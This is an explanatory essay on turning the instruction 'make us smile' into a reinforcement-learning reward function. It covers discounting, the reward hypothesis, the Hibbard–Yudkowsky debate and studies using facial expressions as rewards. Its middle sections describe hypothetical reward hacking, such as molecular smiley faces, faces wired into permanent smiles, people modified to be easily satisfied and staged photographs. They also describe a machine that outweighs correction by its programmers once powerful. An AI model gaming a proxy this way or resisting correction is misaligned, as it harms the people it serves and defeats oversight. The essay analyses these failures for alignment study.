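# Underspecified goals in reinforcement learning: turning "make us smile" into a reward function

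## What a reward function needs that a sentence leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high score. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and robots that walk. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that someone has to write and that gives a number to every step the program takes. The rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. But most of what people want from a machine has no built-in score. They state it in a sentence, and a programmer has to turn that sentence into a reward function.

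"Make us smile" is a familiar example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a machine that meets the goal by paralysing people's facial muscles, as Petersen (2016) recounts in *Superintelligence as superethical*. Long before that could happen, the programmer finds that the sentence does not contain enough information to write the reward function.

### States, actions, rewards and the return

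The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given the state. For a household robot with a camera and a loudspeaker, the state might include where people are sitting and what their faces look like. The actions might include telling a joke, playing a song or leaving the room, and the reward might be 1 for each smile on camera. Training gradually changes the policy so that the robot does more of whatever has led to reward.

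Since a reward arrives at every step, the designer also has to say what total the agent should maximise. That total is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Chance usually plays a part in what happens next, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the ways events could go. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ as exactly this average:

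$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

Discounting keeps the total finite when an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, instead of infinity. The discount factor also shapes behaviour. Murphy illustrates this with five cells in a row, where the agent earns 1 only for entering the goal cell at one end. With $\gamma$ at 0, only the move straight into the goal has any value, so an agent further away has no reason to head towards it. With $\gamma$ at 1, an agent in the middle cell loses nothing by stepping away from the goal, because it can turn round and collect the same 1 later. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it takes the shortest path.

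Murphy leaves the designer to choose the discount factor $\gamma$, as well as the reward function. "Make us smile" specifies neither $\gamma$ nor the length of a time step, and both greatly affect how much later smiles count for the household robot. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a step lasts one second, a smile 69 seconds from now counts half as much as a smile now, and a smile in an hour counts for practically nothing. If a step lasts a day, a smile about ten weeks from now counts half as much as a smile now.

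### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that having any goal is, in effect, maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal. If this idea, known as the reward hypothesis, is right, some reward function captures whatever people mean by "make us smile".

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a matching reward function and discount exist if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four of these come from the classical theory of expected utility:

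- Completeness: for any two gambles, the ordering ranks one above the other or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option.
- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.

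The fifth axiom, which is new, concerns time. If the same step is added to the start of two different histories, the preference between them must weaken by the discount factor for that step.

The theorem concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience and cannot express some ordinary wishes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for certain combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward function expresses the task. For example, a family might want the robot to tell a joke at lunch or at dinner, but not at both. The joke's value at dinner then depends on what the robot did at lunch. Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to the axiom about time and cite later work that fixes them by enlarging the state, which here would mean recording whether the robot has already told the joke. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes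 further and lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions the field should relax.

The axiom that is hard to satisfy for "make us smile" is completeness, which requires that any two outcomes can be compared. The people making the request may well be able to compare a cheerful evening with a gloomy one. But they have probably never compared a cheerful evening for six people with a mildly pleasant month for two, and "make us smile" doesn't specify which is better.

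### Six decisions inside "make us smile"

A programmer who wants to code the sentence has to settle at least the following.

1. What counts as a smile. The candidates include a polite smile at a bad joke, a sleeping baby's reflex and a face in a photograph on the wall.
2. How much smiling there is. The function might pay once per smile, once per second of smiling, or more for a broad smile than for a faint one.
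3. Who "us" is. It could be the person speaking and a friend, everyone in the house, or everyone alive.
4. Over what period. The choice of $\gamma$ is part of this, and so is the question of whether the task ever ends.
5. How to combine the values for different people and different moments. A sum, an average and a minimum can each favour a different policy.
6. What else must be preserved. The speakers presumably want to keep their friendships, their savings and the ability to look solemn at a funeral.

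If each of the six items has just two candidate answers, there are 64 possible reward functions, and a programmer could present any of them as a version of "make us smile".

Goals that don't involve faces or feelings can have the same problem. Petersen makes the same kind of list for "maximize paperclips", which sounds concrete. He asks whether the goal covers staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at first use, or clips in a computer simulation. He also considers giving the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that one. But this leaves "like" undefined, since the machine could match the sample's history or the dust on its surface.

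The sixth item causes a separate difficulty because people tend to express it as a condition, such as "as many smiles as possible, provided that nothing else goes badly wrong". Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate the independence axiom, and their abstract example also applies to the robot. Suppose the household will tolerate an average of one complaint from the neighbours per evening. Plan A produces 10 smiles and no complaints. Plan B produces 20 smiles and two complaints, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to carry out the plan or stay quiet, which produces no smiles and no complaints. With plan A, the household then averages 5 smiles and no complaints. With plan B, it averages 10 smiles and one complaint, which is within the limit, so B is now better.

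No single reward function can yield both rankings. The programmer has to either replace the limit with a rule that subtracts a fixed number of smiles for each complaint (if that number is above five, A wins in both cases), or keep the limit outside the reward function and use a different kind of method. Bowling and colleagues discuss the same worry with an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi's reward function includes a rate at which minutes trade against risk. The instruction "take me to the airport" does not specify that rate, and most passengers would be reluctant to name one.

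### Ambiguous, vague, underspecified, misspecified

Writers use several words for these gaps, often loosely. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations together with spoken instructions, calls the command "Stay away" both ambiguous and underspecified because the speaker has not said what to stay away from. Four words are worth keeping apart because each names a gap that needs a different repair.

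An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. "Make" can mean to give someone a reason, as in "make me laugh", or to compel, as in "make him apologise", and asking the speaker which one they meant clears this up.

A word is vague when its meaning does not settle some borderline cases. Faces range from a straight mouth to a grin, with no natural cut-off between smiling and not smiling. Asking the speaker helps less here, because the speaker has no cut-off either. The programmer must pick a threshold or score smiles by degree.

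An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out information that the reward function needs. "Make us smile" doesn't specify a time period, for example, so that information has to come from somewhere other than the instruction's wording.

A reward function is misspecified when its rewards do not match the intended goal. The intended goal is what the people giving the instruction want, including what they would say about cases they have not considered. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 for every upturned mouth also rewards some grimaces of pain. Murphy uses the word in much the same way, for a reward that an agent may maximise without producing what the user desired.

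An underspecified sentence doesn't always lead to a misspecified reward function, because the programmer may guess the missing details well, or those details may never matter. A clear instruction can still lead to a misspecified function if the code has a bug.

Petersen draws on specificationism, the view in ethics that part of practical reasoning is filling in goals that start out too abstract to act on. On this view, people who want to be happy work out as they go along what being happy would consist of. If that is right, the speakers may have no settled answer to some of the six questions until someone asks, and the programmer then helps form the intended goal as well as record it.

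### A number in every case

A person who hears "make us smile" can leave most of these questions open and deal with them if they ever come up. A reward function leaves none of them open, because a function returns a number for every input. Here is about the shortest program that could serve:

```
def reward(frame):
    faces = find_faces(frame)
    return sum(smile_score(face) for face in faces)
```

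The code contains all six decisions, though the programmer may have thought about only one or two of them. Using `sum` to combine people's scores was probably a conscious choice. `smile_score` is a detector, a program that estimates from sensor data whether the outcome has occurred and how strongly. Its makers determined what counts as a smile when they chose its training pictures, without knowing anything about this household. In practice, "us" means whoever `find_faces` detects in the image, which includes a dinner guest and perhaps a newsreader on the television, but not the person holding the camera.

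Other answers come from defaults that nobody chose. In Python, the sum of an empty list is 0, so an empty room earns the same reward as a room full of people whose faces all score 0. The function also runs once per camera frame, so a smile earns reward in proportion to how long it lasts, and doubling the frame rate doubles the reward for the same smile.

The designer also has to choose what the reward function takes as input. Murphy points out that a single moment is often too little to judge whether an agent has met a goal stated in words, and gives the example of shearing a sheep for its wool in the video game Minecraft. For this reason, the designers of one Minecraft system trained a reward model that takes several recent frames as input. More frames would help with judging smiles too, but the people on the sofa know whether they are amused, and the pictures may not show it. Bowling and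 colleagues allow for this gap in their framework, in which an agent's designer may observe more than the agent does.

The sentence did not mention the neighbours, and the three lines of code made from it leave out their sleep, which therefore has a weight of zero. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between being indifferent and having no preference at all. Someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana is indifferent, which is a judgement about the two. For the absence of any preference, they cite the philosophical literature on whether anyone can rank virtues such as justice and mercy. Numerical rewards cannot preserve this distinction. If two outcomes receive the same reward, the agent treats them as equally good, whether the speakers are indifferent between them or never thought about them.

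In a passage that Petersen quotes, Bostrom described the same difficulty in terms of programming languages: "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives." Primitives are the basic operations built into a language. A programmer who wants to use "happiness" must define it in terms the language already has, which in turn come down to things like arithmetic and the addresses of memory registers. `smile_score` is not a primitive either. Although smiles, unlike happiness, are visible, a program must still compute the score by multiplying and adding pixel brightness values.

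The remark shows that a programmer can't get the concept just by typing the word. Someone or something still has to find the arithmetic, though the remark doesn't show that this is impossible. Bostrom thought that writing out a complete human goal by hand was "hopelessly out of reach", and according to Petersen's summary, his own proposals all have the machine learn its goals instead.

### Rewards learned from examples

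If a reward function is written by hand, a patient reader can find the details that the sentence left out by reading the code. A learned reward function is harder to inspect, and other functions always fit the same evidence. In the extreme case, a function that gives every state the same reward is consistent with any behaviour, because no behaviour scores worse than another.

Hwang and colleagues show how quickly the number of candidate reward functions grows, even in a small task. A robot arm has to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and someone demonstrates a path. From that one path, the robot could infer that it should keep close to the person, or avoid the laptop, or both, or that it should move in curves. For their simulations, the researchers described people's preferences with five features: the distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from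 the person's face, and the tilt of the mug. Each feature could be something to seek, something to avoid or irrelevant. That gives 242 distinct preferences, excluding the one in which every feature is irrelevant.

The robot could try to find the right preference among the 242 candidates by showing a person two paths at a time and asking which is better. Each reply carries at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues note, so the robot would need at least eight replies even if every question split the remaining candidates perfectly. The list is this short only because the researchers had named the five features in advance. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, and a network that learns directly from those can pick up any regularity in the demonstrations.

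The household robot would have the same problem if its owners rated videos of their evenings and a network learned a reward function from the ratings. Suppose the happy evenings were mostly parties, with the lamps on. A function that tracks smiles would fit the ratings, but so would one that tracks lamplight. The two functions would score a scene of people laughing in the dark differently, and the ratings wouldn't determine which score is right. More videos would help if some of them showed such scenes.

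## What counts as a smile

A household could correct a robot that was chasing lamplight by showing it a few videos of people laughing in the dark. Other mistakes are harder to correct. Even a learned function that tracks smiles has to score a grin on a poster, a doll's face and a grimace. If it scores them all as the family would wish, it may still reward the wrong thing, since people can smile without being happy. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over both difficulties, mostly on a public mailing list. Hibbard worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the safety of future AI.

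### Happiness as a source of reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) looked for something better than laws to keep powerful machines safe. One such law is the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought laws are always ambiguous, and he disliked the idea of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, searching them for loopholes like a lawyer.

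He proposed to give machines a motive instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the recogniser into more complex machines as a permanent source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions would count as rewards.

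The recogniser is a detector, like `smile_score` in the household robot, and the engineers would freeze it before the main training starts. Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine that maximised it might earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He did not discuss what the recogniser might wrongly classify as happiness.

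In a message of 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that either a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy a smile recogniser. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quoted the message the next day. Yudkowsky added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

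Hibbard answered that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent machine. In his view, intelligence consists of a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, exercise, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, who at first values only warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, but whose values grow into a rich attachment to its mother. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

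The reply explains how a machine could learn what usually makes people happy, but not why it would limit itself to those things. A reinforcement learner uses its model to find the actions that bring the most reward, and an accurate model would include the fact that mannequins also set off the recogniser. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he doesn't want a doll. The dispute is over whether a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about the wife. Simple values can grow this way in a baby's brain, which is some evidence that it can happen, but not that it happens in every system that learns from reward.

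Hibbard's second argument is harder to dismiss. He argued that a machine can act on a value only if the value is tied to something the machine can observe, so the mannequin objection would count against every such value. He thought Yudkowsky's institute avoided the objection only by leaving its own value words undefined, which let designers interpret them however they liked. The household robot's programmer has the same problem, because any input that replaces smiles on camera in the reward function will have its own equivalent of the mannequin.

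### Molecular smiley faces

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks and used Hibbard's 2001 passage as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with this recogniser built in would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) protested that the example assumed an incompetent version of his idea. He wrote that by the time engineers can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by a molecular picture. In *Reply to AIRisk*, on his website, Hibbard (2006) restated the objection, arguing that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a smiley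 face from a human one.

Hibbard also objected that the draft chapter discussed his proposal next to a failed US Army experiment with neural networks, though he had never suggested using networks like the army's. In Yudkowsky's later, longer account, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then correctly sorted all of another 100 photographs that the researchers had held back, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and said that it might not be true. It still illustrates how a learner can pass a test on held-back examples when those examples share an accidental pattern with the training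 set.

In his first reply, also in *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the problem was general and that a larger network would not help. Even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks. That result looks foolish only to someone who already knows that the programmers wanted tanks. The code determines the machine's behaviour and is not a draft for the machine to check against the programmers' wishes.

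He also described how the mistake could survive training. An early, weak machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to teach it that they aren't smiles. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because the reward from a vast number of tiny faces outweighs the penalty from a few frowning programmers. The claim that correction comes too late depends on a machine with extraordinary powers, but the gap in training applies to any detector, since people can label only the cases that come up before they stop labelling.

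In a second message a few days later, Yudkowsky (2006) conceded to Hibbard that a superintelligence could certainly tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. So could a very simple program, by checking whether the two images are identical strings of ones and zeros. But he denied that being able to tell them apart would lead the superintelligence to classify them as Hibbard hoped.

### Two datasets

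Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) uses a small example to show the difference between telling things apart and classifying them. A machine learns from eleven labelled items. Three smiles are labelled "positive", and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are labelled "negative". The machine later becomes far more capable and encounters eleven new, unlabelled items, including a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (machines that build things out of molecules) and two molecular smiley faces.

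The table applies two possible rules to all 22 items. Rule A counts something as a smile if a living person is smiling. Rule B counts anything that has the shape of a smiling face.

| Items | Label in training | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1 to 3 | positive | smile | smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | negative | not a smile | not a smile |
| Smile 4 | none | smile | smile |
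| Two more frowns, two more cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | none | not a smile | not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | none | not a smile | smile |

Both rules match every label and differ only on the molecular faces. A machine that follows rule B sorts the items by a property they really do share, so it isn't making a factual mistake. It may correctly represent the tiny faces as made of molecules, without feelings, and a different sort of object from a person.

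Each labelled item eliminates only the rules that get it wrong. An earlier version of the example, in the second message of 2006, used dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative items, but no frowns. A machine could have matched all of those labels with the rule "contains a human face". The frowns in the later version eliminate that rule, and a labelled photograph of a smiley badge would help to eliminate rule B.

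The number of others is enormous. Yudkowsky considers black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A rule for sorting them gives a yes or a no for every image, which makes the number of possible rules

$$2^{\left(2^{65536}\right)}$$

Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining rules. After eleven labels, one rule in 2,048 is left, which is still an enormous number of rules. For any unlabelled image, exactly half of the remaining rules classify it as a smile and half do not. So if a learner treated all the remaining rules as equally likely, the labels would not help it classify the molecular faces or the fourth smile.

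Real learners do better than this because they favour some rules over others before they see any data, for instance by preferring smooth boundaries to jagged ones. Computer scientists call this preference the learner's inductive bias. The rule a machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as on the labels, but whether that rule is correct depends on what people want the category for. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting works of art might call the *Mona Lisa* a smiling face, although it is only paint. The owners of the household robot would not want it to earn reward from a print of the same picture above the sofa. Looking more closely at the print can't settle whether it counts as a smile, because the art sorter and the owners are using the category for different purposes.

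Collecting awkward cases and labelling them all works for posters, dolls and smiley badges, but Yudkowsky objects that people have not imagined most of the awkward cases, and that some would need a moral argument before anyone could label them. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece had been in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labelled those pictures.

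Hibbard had replied to the 2006 version of the example within days. In his message of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) argued that people broadly agree about how to classify things, which lets them understand one another. He believed that human brains learn by reinforcement, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine that learns this way could therefore also come to classify things as people do. He argued that practically everyone would agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He accepted that some cases are ambiguous, and claimed only that the machine would match the consensus where there is one. He had described a machine that "recognizes" people and their emotions as accurately as any human, but he accepted the correction that it was better to say the machine classifies them as humans do.

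The argument from counting rules has a good answer. Children learn what a smile is from a limited number of examples and end up agreeing with each other, so the right inductive bias evidently exists. If a machine had a similar bias, it could choose rule A after seeing the same eleven labels. The example of the two datasets shows that labels alone don't guarantee this choice, but Hibbard's argument doesn't require them to.

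His answer depends on rewarding the machine for agreeing with people, which is how it would learn the human consensus. A designer then has to specify what counts as a person and what counts as agreement. By then, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser of 2001 with a 2004 design that keeps learning and earns reward for agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans". The recogniser therefore helps determine whose agreement earns it reward, so an error about who is human can reinforce itself. In Yudkowsky's version of this failure, a crowd of tiny molecular loudspeakers chirps "Yes! Good job!". Hibbard thought that the consensus about the word "human" was strong enough to prevent this. He may have been right about the loudspeakers, but a machine that knows the human consensus might still not act on it.

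### A sign of happiness

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that the recogniser works as Hibbard wanted, so the machine learns a concept that covers every human expression Hibbard would call a smile and excludes everything else. In this scenario, while the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and copies the faces.

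The wired faces and the molecular faces are different kinds of failure. The molecular faces earn reward because the boundary of "smile" is in the wrong place, and a better detector would stop rewarding them. A better detector would still reward the wired faces, because they fall within the boundary people wanted. They are a failure because a smile is only a sign of happiness. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the intended goal. Yudkowsky's two examples from 2003 divide in the same way, since a better detector would reject a mannequin but still accept a person on a euphoria drug, who really is smiling.

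The household robot could run into the second failure without surgery. Most people smile when someone points a camera at them and asks them to. A robot that announced a photograph every thirty seconds would soon annoy the family, but it would still collect real smiles from them, and `smile_score` would measure each one correctly.

Hibbard found a fault in his own proposal that neither description quite fits. By 2008 he was proposing that machines should value people's long-term life satisfaction instead of their visible happiness. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that such a machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He called this a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. He still rejected the claim about tiny smiling faces, and said that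 admitting the true error had made the smiley-face argument moot.

The criticism no longer applies to Hibbard, who had replaced the idea with a newer design, but the argument about categories applies to every detector that learns from examples. The error he named, in which a machine alters people to be satisfied with very little, is in one respect the hardest of the three to fix. A detector with a better boundary would exclude the molecular faces, and a direct measure of happiness, if anyone had one, would exclude the wired faces. But the altered people might really be satisfied, and a perfect measure of satisfaction would then give them the highest score. Anyone who objects to this outcome wants something besides satisfaction, such as for people to remain roughly who they are. That falls under the last of the six decisions inside "make us smile", which is what else must be preserved.

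### Paperclips that could never clip paper

Petersen finds the same two difficulties in the goal "maximize paperclips". He treats it, like "maximize smiles", as a goal that a machine could meet literally but not as intended. Most of his questions are about the boundary of what counts as a paperclip, such as whether staples do. His 20-nanometre clip is something like a molecular smiley face, since it has the right shape but is far too small to hold paper.

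Petersen's last question is whether the machine's clips would still count as paperclips if nobody could ever use them. They would be exactly like the ones on people's desks, but the machine would be turning all the paper and all the people into more clips. Petersen observes that the machine becomes considerably less threatening if an object counts as a paperclip only when it has a realistic chance of being useful.

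This suggests writing the goal's purpose into the definition of a smile, so that a smile counts only if it comes from amusement or pleasure. Faces wired into a smile would then not count, and neither would smiles for the camera. But the detector would have to infer why someone is smiling, and it could be wrong in ways that the family might not notice. The purpose of a paperclip is easier to check, since a machine could at least detect whether there was any paper left to clip.

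If a smile is defined partly by its cause, it matters in practice how well a face reveals that cause. Several research groups have used facial expressions to train or guide machines, and their results give a partial answer.

### Drawings shaped by viewers' faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned to draw common objects and animals from a large collection of human sketches. They argued that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests, which is close to what Hibbard had hoped in 2001. Sketch RNN represents each sketch as a list of 128 numbers, and changing those numbers slightly changes the drawing slightly.

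The researchers first had to find out which expressions go with liking a sketch. In a pilot study, seven people rated a total of 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. An existing detector scored the recordings for several expressions, and the researchers correlated the scores with the ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expression rose exactly in step with the ratings, and −1 that it fell exactly in step as the ratings rose.

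| Expression | Correlation with the viewer's rating |
|---|---|
| Contentment | 0.58 |
| Amusement | 0.55 |
| Concentration | −0.58 |
| Sadness | −0.41 |

These correlations are substantial, but the pilot was small, and a correlation of 0.58 means that contentment accounted for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

For the training data, 28 people looked at 334 sketches, and the system stored the 128 numbers behind each sketch together with the viewer's expressions. One network then learned to predict the expressions from the numbers. A second network learned to adjust the numbers so that the first would predict more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness. This is a generative adversarial network rather than reinforcement learning, which the researchers mention only as a possible next step, but the predicted expressions guide the second network much as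 a reward would.

In a blind comparison of paired sketches, 79 people preferred the adjusted program's drawing 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62 per cent to 38. In a separate test with 76 people and 536 sketches, all four expressions moved in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. The evidence was therefore weaker for contentment, the expression that had best matched people's ratings.

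Jaques and colleagues report that the program seemed to have learned that people smile more, and frown less, at cats with whiskers and larger, smiling faces. The rhinoceroses improved as well, and many of the original sketches had been little better than scribbles. A smiling cat could be a better drawing of a cat, or it could be an easy way to make someone smile. The preference test supports the first explanation, because people chose the new sketches as well as smiling at them. But the test pooled different kinds of sketch, so it can't show which explanation is right for cats.

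Some smiles had nothing to do with the drawings. The researchers noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the webcam display, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. The detector correctly recorded these smiles, but they were misleading as ratings of the sketches. People also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

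The misleading smiles did not ruin the result, probably because the program had so little influence over them. It could change a drawing, but not the webcam display or how amusing people found the whole idea. Yudkowsky had predicted that smiles would be a workable reward for a machine too weak to get them except by pleasing people, as this one was. The experiment supports that part of his argument but does not test his claim about what a more powerful machine would do with the same reward.

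### When people smile at bad news

A smile at one's own face on a screen is at least good-humoured, but people also tend to smile when they are frustrated. Mohammed Hoque and Rosalind Picard, who also worked on the sketching study, reported this in a 2011 paper comparing acted and natural frustration, subtitled *Many people smile in natural frustration*. A joke that falls flat for the fifth time could therefore earn the household robot some of the reward that a successful joke would.

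Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 dollar for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care about each event, and the researchers knew whether it was good or bad for them. Nobody had asked the viewers to teach the taxi. They knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions.

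Smiles made up a large share of the expressions the researchers noted, but they did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Nods tended to follow good events and frowning eyebrows bad ones. Cui and colleagues point out that the finding about smiles contradicts several earlier studies, which had treated every smile as positive feedback. They allow that it may be specific to their setting. People watching a taxi lose their money may well smile ruefully more often than they would at home.

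Faces as a whole were more informative than smiles. A neural network using head movements and many small facial movements ranked the three kinds of event significantly better than chance. Six of the researchers also tried to work out which events were good by watching recordings of the viewers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game, in which they could not tell passengers from parked cars. Only one did significantly better than chance. A family that expects a robot to read amusement from a camera may be asking for something most people would find hard under the same conditions.

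*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) is one of the studies that treated smiles as positive. Five people each drove a simulated vehicle through a maze for about eleven minutes while a webcam recorded them. A network learned to predict how likely a driver was to be smiling from the view through the windscreen. The researchers then added this prediction to the scores that an existing driving program gave each steering angle, so that the vehicle tended to steer towards views like those that had made people smile.

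With the smile-based reward, the vehicle drove for an average of 80 seconds before a collision, compared with 53 seconds for the driving program alone, and covered about 45 per cent more ground. With a reward based on people's physiological responses, it drove slightly longer but covered less ground. The smiles served as a hint about where to drive, and whether the five drivers were happy hardly mattered to the result.

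The researchers reported that their smile detector had a correlation of 0.85 with the judgements of human coders on a large set of natural videos. That figure measures how closely the detector matched people's judgements of what counts as a smile. It doesn't measure what the people in the videos felt, and Zadok and colleagues say they were not trying to model why people smile. A newer detector might reach 0.95, and the household robot would then make fewer mistakes about who was smiling, but it would still need other evidence about who was amused.

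People can also change what their faces mean once they know a machine is learning from them. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam to train a game character in a version of *Super Mario*. The visitors pressed one key to reward the character and another to punish it. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train it, but only the keys did, because reading expressions accurately in a busy museum was too difficult to do live. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with friends or relatives training characters in the same room.

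Afterwards, the researchers trained a network to predict, from two seconds of video around each key press, whether the visitor had pressed reward or punish. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The network was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors who had heard nothing about expressions and saw no leaderboard, and 78 per cent of the time for those who had both the instruction and the leaderboard.

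This difference affected how well the character learned when the researchers replayed the recorded sessions with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. With the visitors who had both, the character scored about 10, compared with about 20 for perfect predictions of their key presses. With the other three groups, it did only slightly better learning from faces than from random feedback.

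Li and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to people exaggerating their expressions when they thought the character could see them. An exaggerated smile is easier to detect, but it is also a different sort of smile, because the visitor makes it on purpose to tell the character that it did well, much as they would press the key. This could help if the family wants to teach the robot and is willing to exaggerate their expressions. It is less useful if the robot is supposed to find out whether people are enjoying themselves, since they may be smiling to get something, as a child might to hear the same song again.

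## Count, duration and intensity

Even if the household robot's detector picks out exactly the smiles the family would, with no posters, dolls or grimaces, the programmer still has to decide how to measure smiling. "More smiling" could mean more smiles, longer smiles or broader smiles, and a robot that maximises one of these may do badly on the others.

### Four measures

To keep things simple, take one person and a detector that reports the intensity of that person's smile once per second. The intensity $x_t$ runs from 0 for no smile to 1 for the broadest smile the detector can register. The programmer could then measure a session in at least four ways:

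- Count: the number of onsets, where an onset is a second with a smile that follows a second without one.
- Duration: the number of seconds in which the person is smiling at all.
- Peak: the highest intensity reached, $\max_t x_t$.
- Summed intensity: the intensities of all the seconds added together, $\sum_t x_t$.

Suppose the robot has four ways to spend a 600-second session. It can hold a conversation, which produces three 20-second smiles at an intensity of 0.6. It can tease the person, which produces 60 one-second smiles at 0.3. It can get the person to hold a fixed grin at 0.2 for the whole session, perhaps by pretending to take a photograph. Or it can tell one excellent joke, which produces a five-second laugh at 1.0 and no other smiles. The highest figure in each column is in bold.

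| Policy | Count | Duration (s) | Peak | Summed intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Teasing | **60** | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Fixed grin | 1 | **600** | 0.2 | **120** |
| One big laugh | 1 | 5 | **1.0** | 5 |

Most families would probably choose the conversation. It comes second on every measure (tied with teasing on duration), so a robot that maximises any one of the four will choose something else.

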